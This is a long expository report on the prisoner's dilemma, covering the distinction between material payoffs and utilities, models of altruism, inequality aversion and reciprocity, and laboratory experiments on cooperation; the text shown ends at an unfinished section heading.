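# Prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory and in life: cooperation between humans, with AI systems and with aliens

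## The prisoner's dilemma and the two meanings of "payoff"

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Researchers in several disciplines have used the game to model problems from arms races to the provision of public goods. A Google Scholar search for its name returned 62,000 results in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

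Much of the evidence on how people play the prisoner's dilemma comes from laboratories, where an experimenter pays volunteers according to what they and a partner choose. "Payoff" can mean the money the experimenter gives a player, or points that convert into money, but it can also mean how much the player wants an outcome, given everything she cares about. A student who would feel rotten about taking a stranger's money may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the money payoffs form one. The more closely the two kinds of payoff match, the better the experiments reflect the incentives people have with one another. The match may be quite different when the partner is an AI system, an alien, or, in a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

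### Why both players defect

C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and the players are Row and Column. Row's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard names. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating against a defector (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

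If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, so she doesn't need to predict what Column will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

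Given that Column defected, Row would have lost a point by switching to C, and the same goes for Column. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only her own move, and it is the only one in the game. Both players can regret the pair of choices, though each controlled only her own.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only her own payoffs for the argument to work. She need not know the other player's payoffs or believe that the other player is rational. In a one-shot game, which is played once with a given partner, the order of the payoffs matters but their sizes do not.

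### Pennies at RAND, and a story about prisoners

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first well-known experiment with such a game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians and other academics after the war to think about military strategy. They wanted to know whether real players would reach the Nash equilibrium, and they picked a game in which the equilibrium paid badly. Two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row.

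Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the stakes, which were in pennies and favoured Column. Mutual cooperation paid Row half a cent and Column a full cent. Mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a cent. A lone cooperator lost a cent, while a lone defector gained one cent (if Row) or two (if Column). A hundred rounds of mutual defection would have left Row with nothing and Column with 50 cents, while a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together, these counts and earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

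One pair of players is too small a sample to generalize from, but Roth notes that later experimenters have often found the same pattern, with cooperation well above zero but far from complete.

The prisoners came a few months later. Albert Tucker, a mathematician who had to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, made up a story for them in a handout that Rasmusen (2005), who later republished it, dates to May 1950. In the familiar version a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Silence is C and confession is D. (The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have reached print only in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa.)

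The story made the game easy to remember, but it also needs a premise that a table of payoffs in pennies leaves unstated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, the premise is that both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare. Without it, the prosecutor's offer no longer determines what a rational prisoner does. Someone who would rather serve ten years than send her brother to prison has no reason to confess, even though the prison terms on offer are the same.

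### The game form and the game

In this report, a game form is the available choices together with their material payoffs (money, points, years in prison). A game is the same choices together with the players' utilities, where a utility is a number for how much a player prefers an outcome, all things considered. The distinction comes from Weibull's *Testing game theory* (2000), which uses slightly different labels. Weibull reserves "game form" for the bare structure of moves and calls it a "game protocol" once material consequences are attached. He complains that experimental economists take great care to specify the protocol but usually just assume the preferences.

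Weibull's main example is a bargaining problem. A proposer can offer a responder either 50 or 10 percent of a sum. If the responder refuses the 10 percent, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the proposer offers 10 percent and the responder accepts. In experiments of this type, many proposers offer a good deal more, and many responders turn down small shares. Researchers first took such results as a refutation of game theory. But Weibull shows that the prediction rests on five assumptions: that the responder prefers a small share to nothing, that she acts on her preferences, that the proposer knows both these things, that he prefers the larger share, and that he too acts on what he knows and prefers. The first assumption is false of many people. A proposer who offers half because he knows he faces such a person is doing what the theory predicts for the game they are playing.

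The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner case, because dominance removes the need for assumptions about what one player knows of the other. Two assumptions remain. The player must prefer the outcome that brings her more money, whatever the other player does, and she must choose in line with her preferences, which includes understanding the instructions. When somebody cooperates, at least one of these assumptions has failed, but the choice alone cannot show which. University of British Columbia's *Prisoner's dilemma* records 53.6 percent cooperation among 28 players in a classroom exercise with the numbers in the table above. This does not by itself show that half the players were irrational, since some may have preferred an outcome that brought them less money.

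One game form can correspond to many games, depending on how the players rank the outcomes. Weibull counts 36 for his three-outcome bargaining form, if each player may rank the outcomes in any order without ties. The same count for the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma gives 24 rankings per player and 576 pairs of rankings, and only one of those pairs is a prisoner's dilemma. Hardly anyone would have most of the other rankings, but one modest change in a player's preferences, such as preferring 3 each to 5 for themselves alone, is enough to make it a different game.

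The central difficulty is that an experimenter controls the game form, while the theorem that rational players defect is about the game. Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, makes the more general point that any experimental design fixes some features of a situation, such as what subjects earn, and leaves others uncontrolled, such as how wealthy they are. A payment schedule also doesn't control how subjects feel about each other's earnings. Experimenters noticed this early. Roth takes a set of bargaining experiments that Nash and three co-authors published in 1954 to suggest that a sense of fairness may sometimes overwhelm the motives the money is supposed to create, so that subjects end up playing a different game from the one intended.

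The RAND players may already have been doing so. Stanford University reports that Row kept defecting at intervals because he was unhappy that Column was earning more than he was. If so, Row cared about the gap between their totals, which the payoffs in the table of pennies did not take into account. But defecting while Column cooperated also earned him an extra half-cent immediately. Nobody could tell from his moves alone whether he defected out of resentment or for the extra money. The evidence for resentment comes from the comments he wrote as he played.

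Experimenters have tried to close the gap by making money matter more. *Economics 207, Experimental Economics* (Crawford, 2002) lists the usual requirement that rewards be large enough to outweigh boredom, altruism and the effort of deciding, and cites one team that told its subjects, "You will be doing us a favor if you maximize your money payoffs." Such an instruction may well bring the game closer to the formal game, but it does so by asking people to set aside the preferences they came in with, which is strange if the aim is to learn about those preferences.

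If utility includes everything a player cares about, the theory may be too easy to satisfy, because any choice can pass as rational. If a player cooperated, she must have wanted to. Testing the theory therefore requires finding out what people prefer by some means other than the choice under test. Weibull suggests asking subjects to rank all the possible outcomes, including who did what, and then checking whether their play fits the ranking. He also notes that subjects who expect the other side to learn their ranking have a reason to misstate it, while those who expect nothing to come of it have no particular reason to be accurate.

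### What repetition changes

Cooperation can be rational if the same two people meet again, even when each player's utility is simply her own points, so that the game form and the game coincide.

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. No round follows the last, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The RAND players instead both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98; Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100. Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the Nash equilibrium as a prediction. John Nash, in comments that Roth reprints, objected that the players had been in "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate ones. He granted that constant defection was still its only exact equilibrium. But he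 thought nobody can reason backwards through a hundred rounds, so players should behave roughly as they would in a game with no fixed end, with a burst of aggression in the final rounds.

For a game with no fixed end he described a strategy that now goes by the name of Grim: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. When does it pay selfish players to stick to it? Let the game continue after each round with probability δ. If both follow Grim, each expects

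R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once, and after that both defect for as long as the game lasts, so she expects

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. A player who defects gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). At a continuation probability of one half, she can expect one later round, so the gain and the loss balance. At three quarters, she expects 12 points from cooperating and 8 from defecting. Waiting to defect later does not help, because the expected number of later rounds is the same in every round the players reach.

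A selfish player would carry out the threat too, because once the other player has turned to permanent defection, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1. The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. If the lopsided RAND game had had an uncertain end, the continuation probability required by the same formula would have been one half to keep Row cooperating and two thirds for Column, who had more to gain from cheating.

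Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, the best reply is still to defect in every round, however long the game is likely to last.

### Assurance games and Chicken

That last situation, where it is best to do whatever the other does, has a name. In an assurance game, or Stag Hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Lowering the temptation in the first table from 5 to 2 is enough to produce one:

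| Assurance game | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The choice between Grim and constant defection has the same structure. If each round has a three-quarters chance of being followed by another, two Grim players expect 12 points each and two constant defectors expect 4 each. When a Grim player meets a constant defector, the defector expects 8 points and the Grim player expects 3.

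Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each prefers to defect (drive on) if the other cooperates, and to cooperate (swerve) if the other defects. Here it is enough to swap P and S in the first table, so that mutual defection becomes the worst outcome of all:

| Chicken | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
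| Row plays D | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In both of these games, unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player's best move depends on what she expects the other player to do. With the numbers above, she does better to cooperate in the assurance game if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate, so all she needs is trust, in the sense of a belief in the other's cooperation strong enough to act on. In Chicken the same belief is a reason to defect, because she does better to drive on if she puts the chance that the other will give way above one third. If the other player promised to cooperate and she believed it, she would cooperate in the assurance game and defect in Chicken, but the promise would make no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where she would defect anyway.

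## How caring about the other player changes the game

Two people who face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma may really be playing Chicken or an assurance game, because each may care about what the other earns. In the 1970s the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut had already drawn much the same distinction as Weibull did between a game form and a game. Their "given matrix", which belongs to the game form, contains the payoffs that a situation gives people. People transform these payoffs according to what they care about and act on the result, the "effective matrix", which belongs to the game.

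Some AI researchers build the transformation into software. The learning agents in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) have a built-in preference for certain divisions of reward between themselves and others. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training such agents, each agent puts a weight between 0 and 1 on every other agent's payoff, where 1 means it values that payoff as much as its own. A programmer can choose this weight, but researchers studying people have to infer it. Even a modest difference in the weight can turn the game into a different one.

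### Altruism

Give Row such a weight, w, and let her utility be her own points plus w times Column's points. With material payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, her utilities are:

| Row's utility | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Row plays D | 5 | 1 + w |

If Row expects Column to defect, she gains one point by defecting too (1 instead of 0), and Column loses four (1 instead of 5). She cooperates if she values four points for Column more than one for herself, which means w is above 1/4. If she expects Column to cooperate, she gains two points by defecting and Column loses three, so she cooperates only if w is above 2/3.

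When both players have the same weight, the game therefore remains a prisoner's dilemma until w reaches 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it is Chicken, and above 2/3 cooperation dominates. At w = 1/2, for example, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to each player and mutual defection 1.5, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2.5. Someone with these preferences would cooperate with a defector, but would defect against a cooperator to gain two extra points for herself. Trust therefore makes her behave worse, because she defects if she thinks the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

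One altruist is not enough for mutual cooperation. If Column is selfish and Row's weight on Column's payoff is above 1/4, Row cooperates despite knowing that Column will defect. Column gets 5 points and Row gets none.

### Inequality aversion, and where trust comes in

An altruist is glad that the person who has just cheated her got 5 points. Many people would resent it. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, in either direction. For two players, the utility of a player who earns x while the other earns y is

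U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures how much a player minds being behind (her "envy"), and β how much she minds being ahead (her "guilt"). A player with guilt of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone who has less. A player with envy of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt lies between 0 and 1, and that nobody's guilt exceeds her envy.

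| Row's utility | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3 | −5α |
| Row plays D | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a defector, Row always does better to defect, since she gets 1 instead of 0 or less. Against a cooperator, she prefers to cooperate if 3 is more than 5 − 5β, which means her guilt, β, must be above 0.4. Two players with that much guilt are in an assurance game.

The two models are more similar than they seem. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who is ahead has utility (1 − β)x + βy, which makes her an altruist with a weight of β / (1 − β) on the other player's earnings. Guilt of 0.4 corresponds to a weight of exactly 2/3, so a player needs the same concern for the other to cooperate with a cooperator in both models. The models differ in how a player treats a defector, because a player who is behind in Fehr and Schmidt's model puts a negative weight on the other's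 earnings.

In the assurance game, a player who wants to cooperate still has to believe that the other will. Take guilt of 0.6 and envy of 0.5, and let p be the probability that Column cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p − 2.5(1 − p) to Row, and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p). Cooperating is better only if p is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. Those numbers are slightly outside the model, as guilt exceeds envy. With the same guilt and envy of 1, p must be above 6/7. With envy of 4, which Fehr and Schmidt attribute to a tenth of the population, it must be above 21/22. In general the threshold is

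p > (1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1),

and no guilt and envy that satisfy the model's assumptions bring it below two thirds.

Trust matters in the prisoner's dilemma when a player's choice depends on what she expects the other to do. A selfish player defects whatever she expects, and an altruist with a weight above 2/3 always cooperates. But a player who is happy to cooperate with a cooperator and hates being exploited needs to be fairly sure that the other will cooperate. Two such players can both defect, although each would have cooperated if she had been sure of the other.

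Only about half the players cooperated in the University of British Columbia's classroom exercise, which had these payoffs. That is less than the two thirds needed for cooperation to be worthwhile to a player who is inequality-averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. If the cooperators were inequality-averse in this way, they must have overestimated how many of their classmates would cooperate. Otherwise they had some other motive or didn't understand the game.

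Row needs much less trust if Column can see her move before he chooses. A Column with guilt above 0.4 will copy her move. Even a selfish Row should then cooperate if she thinks there is more than one chance in three that Column is such a person, because she would be giving up a certain 1 point for the chance of 3. Fehr and Schmidt estimate from bargaining experiments that 40 percent of people have guilt above 0.5, which is enough for her. Oddly, it may not be enough for a fairer-minded Row. If she has envy of 0.5, being exploited is worse for her than just losing a point, so she needs a probability of 7/11.

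### Reciprocity

In both models so far, a player cares only about who gets what. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people also care about each other's intentions. They will make sacrifices to help someone who is being kind to them and to hurt someone who is being unkind, but they are less willing to do either the more they have to give up.

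Rabin measures kindness by comparing what a player gives the other with what she could have given. He takes the midpoint between the most and the least that the other could have received (leaving aside options that are worse for both), and divides the distance from that midpoint by the full range. If Column cooperates, Row can give him 3 points or none. The midpoint is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3, or one half, and defecting has a kindness of minus one half. If Column defects, Row can give him 5 points or 1, and the kindness of her two moves again comes to plus and minus one half. A player's utility is then

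own material payoff + (other's kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

Suppose each point is worth X in the units of this formula. Against a cooperator, Row gets 3X + 0.75 from cooperating and 5X + 0.25 from defecting, so she cooperates if X is below 1/4. Against a defector, she gets −0.75 from cooperating and X − 0.25 from defecting, so she defects whatever X is. Reciprocity therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game at low stakes, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma at high stakes because the model puts an upper limit on kindness but not on money. The threshold of 1/4 doesn't correspond to a dollar amount, and Rabin claims only qualitative results.

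Rabin argues that pure altruism cannot explain why people cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In his version of the game (payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0), cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 points so that the other player gets 4 more. Cooperating with a defector means giving up only 1 point so that the other gets 5 more, so anyone altruistic enough to do the first should also do the second. His argument holds for these payoffs, and for 5, 3, 1 and 0, but not for every prisoner's dilemma. If the temptation were 3.5 instead of 5, an altruist who valued the other's points at 0.3 of her own would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The result depends on whether a player gives up more by cooperating with a cooperator (T − R) or with a defector (P − S). An experimenter who finds conditional cooperation therefore has to check the payoffs before ruling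 out altruism.

The models differ more sharply when cooperation is forced. Suppose Column can only cooperate. Row then chooses between (3, 3) and (5, 0), just as if Column had cooperated freely, so an inequality-averse Row with enough guilt still cooperates. In Rabin's model she defects, because Column has done her no favour. Weibull cites bargaining experiments by Armin Falk and colleagues that support Rabin's model on this point. Their results suggest that more people would accept a tenth of the money if the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing than if it had been to offer an even split.

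If intentions matter, there may be no single effective matrix. Rabin's example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, though he prefers opera and she prefers boxing. If he believes she is going to the boxing because she expects him there, he is glad to go. But if he believes she is going to the boxing while expecting him at the opera, he concludes that she is spoiling her own evening to spoil his, and he may stay at the opera out of spite. Her move and the material payoffs are the same in both cases, but his preference can reverse, so no fixed number in each cell can represent it. The prisoner's dilemma is simpler because cooperating is always the kind move and defecting the unkind one, whatever the players believe about each other.

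### What altruists would need to be paid

An experimenter can also start from the utilities and calculate what to pay the players. For example, she might want two people to face a true prisoner's dilemma, with utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0, knowing that each puts a weight of one half on the other's payoff.

If both cooperate, each must have a utility of 3. Equal payments of 2 achieve this, since 2 plus half of 2 is 3. Equal payments of 0.67 give the utility of 1 for mutual defection. When one player exploits the other, the defector's payment t and the cooperator's payment s must satisfy

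t + s/2 = 5 and s + t/2 = 0.

The second equation gives s = −t/2. Substituting this into the first gives 3t/4 = 5, so t is about 6.67 and s is about −3.33.

| Material payoffs | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | −3.33, 6.67 |
| Row plays D | 6.67, −3.33 | 0.67, 0.67 |

An experimenter who doesn't want to take money from volunteers can add 3.33 to every payment. This raises all the utilities equally, so the players' preferences don't change. The payments are then 10 for the lone defector, 5.33 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator. Relative to what the other player loses, defecting against a defector saves a player much more money than it did with the original payments of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

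The more the players care about each other, the larger the gap between the defector's payoff and the exploited player's must be for the game to remain a prisoner's dilemma. If each player gives the other's payoff 0.9 times the weight of their own, the defector must receive about 26 and the exploited player must lose about 24, while mutual cooperation pays less than 2 each.

At a weight of 1, where each player values the other's payoff as highly as their own, no set of payments can create a true prisoner's dilemma. Both players want the largest possible total and don't mind who gets it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to defect whatever the other does. So if they start from mutual cooperation, Row's defection must raise the total, and Column's must then raise it further. Mutual defection would therefore have a larger total than mutual cooperation, and both players would prefer it. But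 in a prisoner's dilemma both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the payments can't meet both conditions.

### What a cooperator refutes

Weibull argues that bargaining experiments reject a joint hypothesis about preferences, rationality and knowledge rather than game theory itself. The same point applies to the prisoner's dilemma. He asks whether all subjects prefer (D, C) to (C, C) in the one-shot game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thinks that most people do not. Repeated play adds the hypothesis that a player cares only about her total earnings over all the rounds. A subject who cares who defected first, or whether a defection was retaliation, is not playing the textbook repeated game, even if she is otherwise selfish.

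Social preferences also make defection harder to interpret. Unlike a selfish player, an inequality-averse player bases her choice on what she expects the other player to do. A subject who defects may therefore be selfish, or she may feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator but doubt that the other player will cooperate. If she is mildly altruistic, so that her preferences turn the game into Chicken, she may have defected because she expected the other player to cooperate. Since cooperators may also have misread the instructions, the share of people who cooperate is a poor measure of how many care about their partners.

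Weibull points out that one player's preferences may depend on the other's. Someone may want to share only with a person who would share with her. If both players are like this, the same payoffs can support one game in which both are generous and another in which both are selfish. There may even be no game. Weibull imagines a younger sibling who wants whatever the elder wants, and an elder who wants to be different. Whatever preferences we assign them, one of the two will want to change theirs.

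### Does defection follow from the meaning of "payoff"?

Ken Binmore, a British game theorist, goes further. He thinks that once people understand what the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma mean, there is nothing left to argue about. Lehtinen (2011) quotes his argument at length and disputes it in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*.

According to Binmore, a modeller chooses the payoffs to fit what Row would do, so it is a mistake to say that Row defects because 5 is more than 3. The modeller first asks what Row would do if she knew that Column was going to cooperate. If she would defect, he writes a larger number for (D, C) than for (C, C). He then asks what she would do if she knew that Column was going to defect. If she would defect again, he writes a larger number for (D, D) than for (C, D). Since Row would defect in both cases, if she is consistent she will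 also defect when she can only guess what Column will do. If she cooperates, the modeller wrote down the wrong numbers and the game wasn't a prisoner's dilemma.

Lehtinen agrees that we should expect people to defect in a real prisoner's dilemma, but he denies that they do so by definition. Row's choices in the game cannot define her payoffs, because she never chooses among the four outcomes. She picks C or D, and the outcome also depends on Column's move. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who can accept or refuse. Darcy presumably prefers one answer to the other, but no choice of his could reveal this preference, because Elizabeth decides the answer.

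Binmore can reply that he means hypothetical choices, the ones Row would make if she already knew Column's move. Lehtinen accepts that hypothetical choices can define payoffs. But they are choices in a different situation from the game, and if they settle how Row plays, it is hard to see why other hypothetical choices shouldn't count too. For example, Row would choose mutual cooperation if she were offered a choice between (C, C) and (D, D). Lehtinen doesn't want to count that choice either. He argues that some further principle has to connect what Row would do if she knew Column's move with what she does when she doesn't know it.

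The obvious principle is that Row maximizes her expected utility. If Column cooperates with probability p, defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, and cooperating is worth 3p. Defecting is better by p + 1 whatever p is. Few arguments in game theory are more compelling, but a real person might not follow it. She might defect if she knew that Column had cooperated, defect if she knew that he had defected, and still cooperate if she didn't know which he had done. Binmore would have to say that she has no payoffs for a theorist to write down, while Lehtinen would say that she is in a prisoner's dilemma and playing it badly.

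Lehtinen's description seems better, because it allows that people might make mistakes in a true prisoner's dilemma, and an experiment could look for those mistakes. The dispute matters less for interpreting cooperation in games played for money, because both men would say that a rational player who cooperates there must want something besides her own money.

### Can the theory be wrong?

That answer brings back the worry that any choice can pass as rational. Lehtinen discusses a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one. These choices look inconsistent until the theorist redescribes the outcomes, so that taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. The redescription is surely correct, but the theorist needs to know about table manners to see this and couldn't have learned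 it from the two choices alone. If theorists could redescribe the outcomes whenever choices looked inconsistent, the requirement of consistency wouldn't rule anything out.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring preferences separately, as Weibull proposed. Gintis (2005), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, stresses that rational choice theory requires people's preferences to be consistent but not necessarily selfish. He describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, who gave people money to divide with a passive partner. They varied both the sum and how much the partner received for each dollar given up, which was sometimes more than a dollar and sometimes less. About 75 percent of the subjects gave something away, and 98 percent made choices that passed a standard test of consistency. A subject would fail the test by, for instance, paying extra for a division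 they had earlier turned down in favour of a cheaper one.

Such choices help show where a player falls relative to the thresholds for altruism. Someone who would pay a dollar for her partner to receive four, but not for him to receive three, gives his payoff a weight between 1/4 and 1/3. If she is a simple altruist, she should cooperate with a player she expects to defect and defect against one she expects to cooperate. Her actual move could refute this prediction.

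Fehr and Schmidt tried something similar on a larger scale. They estimated guilt and envy from bargaining experiments and applied the estimates to other games. In one of these games, four people choose how much to put into a common fund, which pays each of them half of the total contributed. One member with too little guilt is enough to undo cooperation. If 40 percent of people have guilt above 0.5, the chance that all four members of a random group do is only 2.56 percent, so the model predicts that contributions will nearly always collapse. In the experiments they collected, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. That is a fair success for estimates taken from a different game, though the model does not explain the other 27 percent well, and Fehr and Schmidt call the test crude.

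According to Lehtinen, Binmore objects to social utility functions of this sort because people's behaviour in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma changes markedly as they gain experience, so a function fitted to beginners will fail to predict what the same people do later, let alone in other games. He suspects that beginners are following a habit suited to the repeated dealings of ordinary life. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious habit is as much a psychological hypothesis as a dislike of inequality, and no easier to observe. Binmore's demand that a utility function predict new choices is still reasonable, because one that fits only the choices it was derived from explains very little.

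Reciprocity also makes it hard to carry preferences from one game to another. Andreoni and Miller's passive partners had done nothing kind or unkind, so how much people gave them may be a poor guide to how the same people would treat a partner who could have cheated them. It would be better to measure preferences in the game people are about to play, but they may then misreport their preferences to influence their opponents. To avoid this, Weibull suggests that each subject report her preferences, the experimenter program a computer "clone" to act on them, and the subject then play for money against the other subjects' clones. Her report doesn't affect how those clones play, so she has no reason to lie. Weibull acknowledges that people may have different preferences when they know they are playing against a computer.

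## Laboratory experiments between humans

Altruism, guilt and reciprocity all predict that more people will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if mutual cooperation pays more. Selfish players should still defect, as long as exploiting a cooperator pays even more. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) tested these predictions on 348 students in Santa Barbara, California.

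### Raising the reward

Each student played once with an anonymous partner. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator got $1, and two defectors got $2 each. Two cooperators got $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session. After choosing, the students guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, and earned $3 if they came within five percentage points. Another 199 students read the instructions and made the same guess without playing.

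| Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | 28% | 46% |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 30% | 56% |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 43% | 63% |

Each extra dollar raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points among students from the same university, so a cooperation rate depends on the payoffs as well as on the people. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate needs guilt above 2/3 to cooperate too when the reward is $3, but only above 1/6 when it is $6. Someone with guilt of 0.4 would be in a true prisoner's dilemma at $3 and might be in an assurance game at $6.

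Players also expected more cooperation when the reward was higher, and those who expected more were more likely to cooperate. Only one of the 24 players who thought that fewer than 10 percent of the others had cooperated chose to cooperate, while all 12 who guessed 90 percent or more cooperated. Players who want to cooperate with cooperators and hate being exploited would behave like this, but simple altruists would not. When the reward is $6, cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other $5, whatever the other does, so an altruist's expectations should not affect the choice. Yet at that reward, the average guess was 68 percent among cooperators and 43 percent among defectors.

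It is hard to tell whether people cooperated because they expected others to, or expected others to because they had cooperated themselves. Players made their guesses after choosing, and a defector may like to think that everyone else defected too. Non-players had no choice of their own to justify, but their guesses also rose with the reward, so the payoffs must affect expectations directly to some extent. At the lowest reward, however, non-players guessed twice the true rate of cooperation. When Charness and colleagues took players' guesses into account, an extra dollar of reward raised cooperation by about 3 percentage points instead of 12. If beliefs do cause choices, a higher reward increases cooperation mostly because people expect it to make others cooperate.

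### Do people prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation?

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player doesn't need to guess what the first will do. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) used this feature to measure preferences over the outcomes. Their team included Fehr and Weibull, who had earlier asked whether all subjects prefer defecting against a cooperator (D, C) to mutual cooperation (C, C).

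The subjects were 96 students in Zurich in 2003. T, R, P and S were 50, 30, 10 and 5 points, and 10 points were worth 3 Swiss francs. Each student chose a move as first mover and, as second mover, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. A die then determined which decisions counted. If the first mover cooperated, the second mover could cooperate, which gave each of them 30 points, or defect, which gave the second mover 50 and the first mover 5. If the first mover defected, the second mover could defect too, which gave each of them 10 points, or cooperate, which gave the second mover 5 and the first mover 50.

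Forty-five of the 96 students (47 percent) returned cooperation, which means that they preferred (C, C) to (D, C). Of these, 36 would defect against a defector and 9 would cooperate with anyone. Another 45 students always defected. The remaining 6 defected against cooperators and cooperated with defectors.

Only the 45 who always defected had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. If the experimenters had paired people at random, only about 22 percent of pairs with these payoffs would have been in a true prisoner's dilemma, where both players have such preferences. In this group, 53 percent chose to exploit a cooperator, so Yudkowsky's view that most people would rather not do so was slightly too optimistic.

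These payoffs also make it possible to rule out simple altruism as the reason for returning cooperation. Returning cooperation costs the second mover 20 points and gives the other player 25, so an altruist would need to put a weight of at least 0.8 on the other's payoff. Cooperating with a defector costs 5 points and gives the other player 40, so a weight of 1/8 is enough. Anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation should therefore also cooperate with a defector, but 36 of the 45 students who returned cooperation did not. The 6 students who did the opposite of the first mover may have been confused, but their choices also fit an altruist with a weight between 1/8 and 0.8, for whom the game is Chicken.

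First moves reveal much less about preferences. A selfish first mover may cooperate because she hopes the second mover will reciprocate. Given how the students responded, she could expect 16.7 points from cooperating and 16.3 from defecting. Of the 45 students who always defected as second movers, 13 cooperated when moving first.

The students' beliefs also differed. On average, those who always defected thought that 35 percent of second movers would return cooperation, while the conditional cooperators thought 67 percent would. Miettinen and colleagues estimated that a student's guess depended mostly on the true rate, but also on what the student would have done and, to a lesser extent, on how much better off she would be if the second mover cooperated. This supports the suspicion that people base their guesses about others partly on themselves. It also helps explain why 92 percent of the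 conditional cooperators cooperated as first movers, even though inequality aversion should have made them warier of doing so if their beliefs had been accurate.

A player's second move may not show what she wants in the simultaneous game. The second mover knows that the first mover took a risk by trusting her, and she may want to repay that trust. Or she may suspect that he cooperated only for selfish reasons, and feel that she owes him nothing. Either way, a reciprocator could value an outcome of 30 points each differently when both players move at once.

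### Which utility function fits best?

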